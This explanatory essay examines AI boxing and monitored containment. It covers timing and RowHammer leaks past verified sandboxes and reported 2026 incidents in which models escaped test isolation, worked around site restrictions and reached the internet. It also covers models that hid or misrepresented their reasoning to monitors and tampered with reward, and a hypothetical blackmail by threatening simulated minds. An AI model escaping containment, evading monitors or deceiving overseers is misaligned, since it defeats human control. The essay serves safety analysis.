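Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Tests can't cover that many inputs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second, but a proof can cover them all in a few pages.

Engineers would verify the box, not the AI inside it, so undecidability is no obstacle. They can write the box's software simply enough to make a proof feasible. For instance, they might prove that no program inside the box can read or change memory outside it. They could even accept a proof from an AI they distrust, as long as they had stated the theorem themselves and trusted the program that checked the proof.

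The theorem is hard to state correctly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. For example, a theorem might establish that a sandbox never sends a message to the network, but rely on a model of the computer that has no clock. An AI could then signal by varying how quickly it answers, without contradicting the proof. Lampson's leak through processor load would get past such a theorem in the same way.

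Hardware can also violate the assumptions of a well-stated model. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. An attack called RowHammer makes this false on some computers. The attacking program repeatedly accesses certain rows of memory, which disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and changes data the program has no permission to touch. *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that researchers have done this from inside a web browser's JavaScript interpreter, which is supposed to keep programs away from the machine's memory. Engineers can add RowHammer to the model and prove a new theorem, but only because somebody discovered the attack.

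Verification is still useful. A proof rules out a large class of ordinary programming errors, which most attacks on sandboxes exploit, and engineers can use its list of assumptions to see where other weaknesses might be. They can then measure the radio emissions, test the memory and put a second, different barrier behind the first.

Some of those assumptions will be about people. A proof can assume that nobody connects the computer to a network, but keeping that true takes locked doors, training and inspections. *The AGI Containment Problem* says developers may create such connections themselves to get around a technical problem, which they could do without ever having spoken to the AI.

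## How do AI developers contain and watch their strongest models in 2026?

In 2026, some of Anthropic's strongest models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In July, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a similar test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

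Neither company was trying to hold a superintelligence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that even their unreleased models have yet to surpass people in virtually every field. The models also differ from the oracles best suited to Bostrom's box, because their makers want them to act as well as answer questions, and they write and run software, use websites and work in large teams. Current practice is therefore good evidence about whether people can keep a box closed and respond to its alarms, but much weaker evidence about whether a box would hold something cleverer than its builders.

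### Cutting off the internet

Both companies have responded by disconnecting their models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models (its most capable ones) without live internet access, according to its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI has placed three barriers between these models and the internet, and continually has its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI's reason is that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Alignment, which here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, is a form of what Bostrom calls motivation selection.

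Anthropic tightened its testing rules twice in 2026. In August, it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It would now run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and require testers to check before each one that the environment was sealed. In October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

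In Bostrom's scheme, keeping an AI off the internet is the first step of informational containment. For a software agent, it also provides much of the physical containment, because such an agent acts on the world mainly by sending commands to other computers. These measures restrict what a model can reach, but they don't protect the researchers who read what it writes. Bostrom proposed limiting the AI to a teletype and yes-or-no answers to provide that protection.

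The July incidents also suggest that what people tell a model about its containment affects how it behaves. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. When it met evidence that the connection was real, it may have explained the evidence away and kept attacking what it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has not finished investigating, and it also blames recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. But the case poses a problem for Bostrom's idea that an AI might behave well because it suspected that its world was a simulation, because an AI that believes nothing around it is real may also conclude that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, instead of telling it that it can't.

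### Alarms and off switches

Anthropic has built a classifier that closely resembles one of Bostrom's behavioural tripwires. The classifier is a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones as they happen. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking actions in advance improves on Bostrom's radio detector, at least for the kinds of action the classifier recognises.

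Anthropic uses a similar classifier during training, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Without that change, training might have taught the model to hide its escape attempts.

OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models in research. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it calls security staff and the system automatically stops the job. OpenAI also has a central off switch, which stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The switch works even if the researchers who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it, and the output also stops if the central system fails. A tripwire is of little use without such a switch, but the switch is not itself a tripwire because someone or something has to give the order.

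A 35-second delay would be more than a year for Vinge's prisoner, but with today's models, the number of agents matters more than their speed. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and a team of that size does about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

People can add a much longer delay. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running another two and a half hours. A team of 10,000 agents would do 25,000 hours of work in that time. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. A faster shutdown switch would not have helped much if people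 spent most of the delay deciding whether to use it.

Anthropic has had a related problem with the automated monitors that check its training environments, the sets of tasks it trains its models on. The monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Bostrom's worry about false alarms applies to these reviewers too.

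A safeguard can also fail without setting off an alarm. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

### Leaving the box in stages

Bostrom's overseers have to decide when to give an AI more access to the world. OpenAI has organised this decision into three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move:

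| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Closest part of Bostrom's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Boxing and tripwires |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Motivation selection and tripwires |
| Release | A much wider range of users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards | Motivation selection and tripwires |

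The model leaves the box at the second stage, before its public release. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, because the model's actions can now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its AI. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment first, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if, for instance, it writes down its intention to cheat.

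These tests are sensible, but a model planning a treacherous turn would also try to pass them. OpenAI also introduced monitoring of everything its Astra model does on a task, including its written reasoning (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which teaches a model by rewarding successful results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. To make a good safety case, developers would at least have to write down the assumptions that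 could make containment fail if they are wrong.

Overseers can also undo training. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before these habits appeared, and changed the training environments. Monitored containment is supposed to make such resets possible, and this one worked because the fault was visible and recent.

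Anthropic later showed why such corrections matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. Like the imagined AI that played *Super Mario Bros.*, this model sought a high score. In simulated tests, it tended to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

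### Low risk, for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers of the models the company had in mid-July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In the report, Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to limit catastrophic harm if it knows a model is misaligned, or if the misalignment appears only in particular contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows, which is the case for which Bostrom proposed a box. Anthropic's reassurance about that case therefore rests largely on its claims that such misalignment is very unlikely and that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.

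METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

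The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers' reasoning matters more for the future than the word "low". If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do great harm, each improvement weakens the case for its safety, and developers have to rely on safeguards instead, at the point where those safeguards are hardest to test.

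To notice that point, a developer needs something like Bostrom's ability tripwires. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research, but people have to judge whether a model has crossed it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. As ai.rud.is points out, part of the difficulty is that the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer show how much it has improved.

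### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

More than two dozen insiders told Mills in November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. The insiders described models that were very hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some think researchers will find a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

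An intermediate proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use, while outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses the models itself. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

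Restricting a model to internal use has advantages. Criminals can't ask it for help, and the company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion customers and withdraw the model more easily if something goes wrong. But limiting who may use the model may leave the model itself under few restrictions. OpenAI's staff-use stage already allows the model access to the internet and the company's source code, which would put it in a very good position to influence the design of its successor if it tried.

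Anthropic's own risk assessment supports its reply. When misalignment is known or appears only in particular contexts, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. If that is right, keeping a model internal would protect the public from people who want to misuse it but would leave most of the danger from the model itself.

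## If the box held, would that be enough?

Even if a box worked perfectly, so that the superintelligence inside never escaped and its answers never manipulated the overseers, Bostrom would not consider the control problem solved. Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, on how to give an AI values, opens on page 185 by calling capability control, which includes boxing, "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Chapter 9, which covers boxing, does not include this verdict.

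Bostrom argues that people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep the superintelligence confined for ever. A box with a 1% chance of failing each year has an even chance of failing within 69 years. Even if the box could not fail, its owners could choose to open it, and each new generation of owners would be tempted by what a free AI could do for them. They could also destroy the AI, an option Bostrom's remark leaves out. That would end the danger from that system, but people would still know how to build another and have the same reasons to do it.

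The word "auxiliary" matters too, because a box can help with motivation selection. Bostrom writes that an AI that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent anything as complicated as human happiness, while a superintelligent one may resist any attempt to change its goals. One possible solution, motivational scaffolding, is to give the AI a simple goal at first and replace it once the AI has the concepts to represent a better one. The AI has a reason to resist the replacement, since the simple goal is its final goal, so Bostrom suggests limiting its powers until its makers have made the change. The box only has to hold until then, and perhaps only against an AI that is not yet superintelligent.

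Some critics think giving an AI good motives would be much easier than Bostrom believes. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same series of reading-group notes, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who considers understanding human ethics one of the easier problems in AI. An AI would need that understanding to manipulate people well, and Davis finds it hard to see why it should then be difficult to make it follow human morality. He suggests choosing admirable people who are dead, so the AI can't manipulate their preferences, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

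One commenter replied that the AI could rewrite the books that describe these people. Bostrom agrees with Davis that a superintelligence should easily work out what people mean, but the orthogonality thesis implies that it may still not care. Davis gives good reason to expect that the AI would understand but little reason to expect that it would care. If Davis is right about both, a box would have to hold for much less time.

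### Safety against usefulness

A superintelligence would be safest sealed in a vault and never consulted. But its owners would then get nothing in return for the money they spent and some risk of an escape, so they would have done better not to build it.

At the other extreme, people carry out every plan the AI proposes. Even if the box works perfectly, the AI then has much the same effect on the world as if it were free, only more slowly. It can do harm this way without any hidden aim. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the stated goal in a way nobody intended, and points out that an oracle can cause one if a user asks for a plan and then follows it. For example, a government might ask for the cheapest way to cut recorded crime by 90% and adopt, without examining it, a plan that makes crimes extremely hard to report.

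Most overseers would want something in between, and their choice depends on how much they can check. If they can properly examine 50 plans a year, carrying out only those would make little use of a superintelligence, but carrying out 1,000 would mean trusting 950 they hadn't properly examined. If they doubled the number they can examine, they could use twice as many plans with the same care.

Tighter restrictions on the AI lack this advantage, because they usually make it safer by making it less useful. Bostrom describes the same dilemma for stunting. An AI with too few limits might work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one with too many is "just another piece of dumb software".

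### Rivals without boxes

Even if the box holds, a project controls only its own AI. In her notes in *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace says boxing may only stall a superintelligence until someone less careful builds an unconstrained one that overtakes it. She compares this with slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a better solution. Similarly, Bostrom says a heavily stunted AI would be safe, but some other system would set off explosive growth in machine intelligence instead, perhaps slightly later.

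Suppose ten projects each have a 5% chance of letting a superintelligence out in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one project makes its box perfect, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. These figures are made up, but they show how little one project's precautions may achieve if the others don't take similar ones.

A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* complained that the other commenters kept writing about what "we" should do with an AI, as if everyone who might build one were on the same side. International politics has many sides with incomplete information and partly conflicting values, and arms races happen even when none of the states involved is a rogue state. A single country may have several security agencies that keep secrets from each other and compete for funding, and some will be more careful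 than others.

Careless rivals are a bigger problem for boxing than for motivation selection, though they would endanger even a project that had solved motivation selection. An unboxed superintelligence that shared its makers' goals might be able to stop a rival's AI or protect people from it. A boxed one could help only as fast as its overseers could read, check and act on its advice.

This objection seldom appears in papers on boxing, though it is obvious once stated. Two participants on LessWrong, a website where people have long debated AI risk, disagreed about whether researchers had overlooked it. One was sure that everyone who had made useful progress on oracles considered it a "world-ending failure" to let several organisations have one for a significant time. According to this participant, those researchers really wanted to know whether a project that had the only oracle for six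 months could use it to save the world.

One criticism of the papers by Chalmers, Yampolskiy and others is that they discuss only whether containment is feasible, which leaves the impression that it would be enough. In informal debates, people usually respond to boxing proposals by saying that nobody can box an AI cleverer than themselves. The discussion then turns to whether intelligence is magic, although the argument about rivals would apply even if the box were perfect.

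The first participant's explanation was that researchers are reluctant to say publicly that they see no good outcome unless a project with the right aims gains a decisive lead, because to outsiders this would sound too much like asking to run the universe. That motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is one person's impression of what colleagues privately believe, and the participant admitted that the claim was hard to evaluate.

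The second participant's complaint applies fairly well to the 2012 paper on oracles. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that their search for control methods has been generally discouraging and that physical methods are not enough. But they hope for technical remedies, such as more firmly defined limits on what the AI may affect in space and time, which would make a careful project safer without restraining a careless one.

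### What a temporary box could achieve

Even a few months could be valuable if people used them well. Bostrom suggests limiting an AI's hardware during development and preventing it from acquiring particular abilities, so that its makers can slow its progress and test it at several levels short of superintelligence. A fault they find at a lower level will probably have done less damage, and they will have a better chance of understanding the system.

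A boxed AI could also help people learn to build AI that doesn't need a box. In one of Bostrom's examples, a team asks an untrusted oracle whether the design of a new AI, intended to be safe, has a significant flaw. If it does, the oracle must explain the flaw in at most twenty words. People can often confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the explanation carries at most about 266 bits, or 33 bytes, which leaves the oracle little room to argue for anything else.

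An answer of "no flaw" is much less useful, since an oracle that wanted people to build a faulty design would give the same answer. The oracle could also be selective about which flaws it reports. Suppose a team has five designs, each with one serious flaw, and the oracle explains the flaws in four of them. All four explanations are true, but the team may then build the fifth. The team can protect itself by using the oracle only to find faults and never to approve a design. Bostrom also advises limiting how many such questions people ask and how much detail of the answers they read.

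Grace thinks a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable situation. If rivals are the main danger, the help has to reach them too. A careful project could publish the flaws its oracle had found, and its rivals could confirm them without trusting the oracle or the project. But some discoveries about safe designs might also help a careless project build a more capable AI, so the overseers would have to decide what to publish.

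The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives boxing a similar role as a fallback. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers rather than a general-purpose agent. He still expects the oracle to have an incentive to escape.

Russell's preferred long-term solution is a form of motivation selection. The AI would aim only to satisfy human preferences, but would start out uncertain what they were and learn about them from people's behavior. Russell would build an oracle if there were no time to get this right. That advice is sensible if time is that short, but a developer that follows it gives up much of the market for AI agents to competitors that don't.

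### Neighbours who keep the law

The economist Robin Hanson asks what makes it possible to live safely alongside strangers. In Grace's summary, people trust their neighbours because the same institutions keep the peace among all of them, and they can do so without being confident that they share the same values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people mainly want immigrants to be productive and law-abiding, and should want the same from robots. He adds that people claim to like wild animals but don't really like them much, because the animals neither keep the peace nor make productive partners.

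Hanson applies this even to robots far more capable than people. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a passage that compares the situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so it matters most that the inhabitants respect their property. If the robots dealt with people under the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expects human savings could buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

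Hanson was mainly criticising the preoccupation with an AI's values, but the advice also counts against boxing. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that people and robots live intermingled and share institutions for keeping the peace, so that many alliances include members of both groups. A boxed AI is almost completely segregated, owns nothing and has no allies, so it has no stake in the law. Hanson adds that people do have some reason to fear robots, and that the robots' values make some difference.

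As Bostrom argues, though, a superintelligence with a decisive lead could ignore the law. Even if several AIs kept one another in check, each would use its share of the world's resources for its own goals. Bostrom compares this to a billionaire who endows a charitable foundation and lets a random word generator choose its mission. The foundation would have to obey the law and would not threaten humanity, but the money would be wasted. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?* makes a similar point by contrasting what people gain from trading with the world economy and what they would gain if the economy wanted above all to please them.

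The retirement comparison also depends heavily on who owns capital. Bostrom notes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and their income from it could grow enormously even if machines did all the work. But in Denmark and Sweden, both rich countries, about 30% of people reported owing more than they owned. Such people would depend on pensions, charity or taxes on those who had done better.

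Hanson's proposal therefore seems best suited to a world with many AIs of similar ability, while a box is more relevant to a single AI that nothing else could restrain. The two ideas overlap when it comes to developers. Shared institutions may be the only way to answer the objection about rivals, because one developer's box does not restrain the AIs its rivals build, but a law could require every developer to use one.

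### Which humans decide?

Monitored containment is supposed to leave the decisions to people, but it doesn't determine which people. Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, the same kind of lead that would make an uncontrolled AI dangerous. A dictator might ask an honest oracle how to identify every potential dissident and get a correct answer. No tripwire would trigger, and checks of the answer would find nothing wrong, because the AI had done exactly what its operator wanted.

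This resembles the principal-agent problem between a project's sponsor and its staff, except that the public is the principal and the whole project is its agent. The sponsor can use background checks and auditors who report to it to guard against a disloyal programmer, but these don't protect the public from the sponsor. If a company kept its strongest models for internal use, as some people at AI companies propose, it would keep the power that comes with them.

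One safeguard is to share control of the AI, so that nobody can question it unless several independent institutions agree. Bostrom thinks the rules about which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report the answers could be very important, partly because an unwise operator could be harmed too. But shared control takes time, and each institution would have to resist the temptation to use the AI alone.

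Bostrom also suggests an oracle that refuses to answer if it predicts that the consequences would be catastrophic by some rough standard. This might stop a reckless operator. But it would also give the AI a veto over human decisions, and the overseers might be unable to tell an honest refusal from a manipulative one.

Bostrom also considers giving the power to no one. A sovereign, an AI that acts on its own initiative, could have a goal such as bringing about whatever is fairest and morally right, without anyone knowing in advance what that would involve. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls' "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Groups that distrusted each other might find it easier to agree to such an AI than to an oracle that one of them controlled.

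However, choosing a sovereign means giving up the box. A sovereign designed to resist a corrupt owner's attempts to change its goals would also resist an honest owner who had found a mistake in them. Bostrom declines to say that an oracle is simply the safer choice, because a box protects people from the AI but not from whoever controls it.

### Harm inside the box

A box that prevents an AI from harming anyone outside would not protect conscious beings that the AI might create inside it. Bostrom calls wrongs committed within an AI's own computations "mind crime." To predict how people would react to a new tax, for instance, a superintelligence might simulate them in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It might expose the simulations to distressing conditions, record their reactions, and then delete them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment.

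If an AI simulated a million people for one day each to answer a single question, they would have about 2,700 years of experience between them. Bostrom imagines trillions of simulations and compares the possible result to genocide. He does not claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much depends on what their lives are like. Nobody knows whether a computer simulation can be conscious. But even if there were only a one in a thousand chance that a trillion simulations were all conscious, the expected number of conscious minds would be a billion.

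Some precautions against the AI could make this problem worse. Christiano's encrypted box would hide any suffering inside it, along with everything else. Interpretability tools, which researchers develop mainly to detect dangerous plans, might also help them notice that an AI was modelling people in great detail. Overseers could lower the risk by preferring questions that don't require a model of human minds, such as whether a compound binds to a protein.

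Mind crime also gives a boxed AI a threat that it could carry out without escaping. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might blackmail people outside by threatening to mistreat conscious simulations. The overseers might be unable to check whether the simulations existed. They could remove much of the AI's incentive to make such a threat by deciding beforehand to shut it down if it ever did, but a shutdown would also end the lives of any simulated people.

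The boxed AI may be capable of suffering or have other interests that matter morally. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) point out that safety measures can involve constraining, deceiving, watching or altering an AI, all of which would raise serious ethical questions if done to a human. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both.

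Quarantine is a helpful comparison. People may confine a traveller who could be carrying a dangerous disease, even though the traveller has done nothing wrong, but they owe the traveller decent conditions and release as soon as it is safe. On these grounds, a temporary box would be easier to justify than a permanent one. The builders could also store an AI they had shut down instead of deleting it. Storage would be cheap, and they could restart the AI if they later decided they had treated it unfairly.

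Honesty may also serve both aims. A decoy that tests an AI also deceives it, and an AI that expects deception has less reason to believe its overseers when they promise a reward for cooperation. Overseers would lose a useful deterrent if they gave up decoys, but they could keep using them, tell the AI that they do, and still honor every promise they make to it.

Concern for the AI's welfare could also make overseers easier to manipulate, since an AI that wanted to get out might claim to be suffering whether or not it was. Blake Lemoine was moved by a far simpler system. Someone who never talks to the AI could investigate such claims, using evidence from its internals as well as its words. If the claims seemed credible, the overseers could change the AI's tasks or pause it without letting it out.
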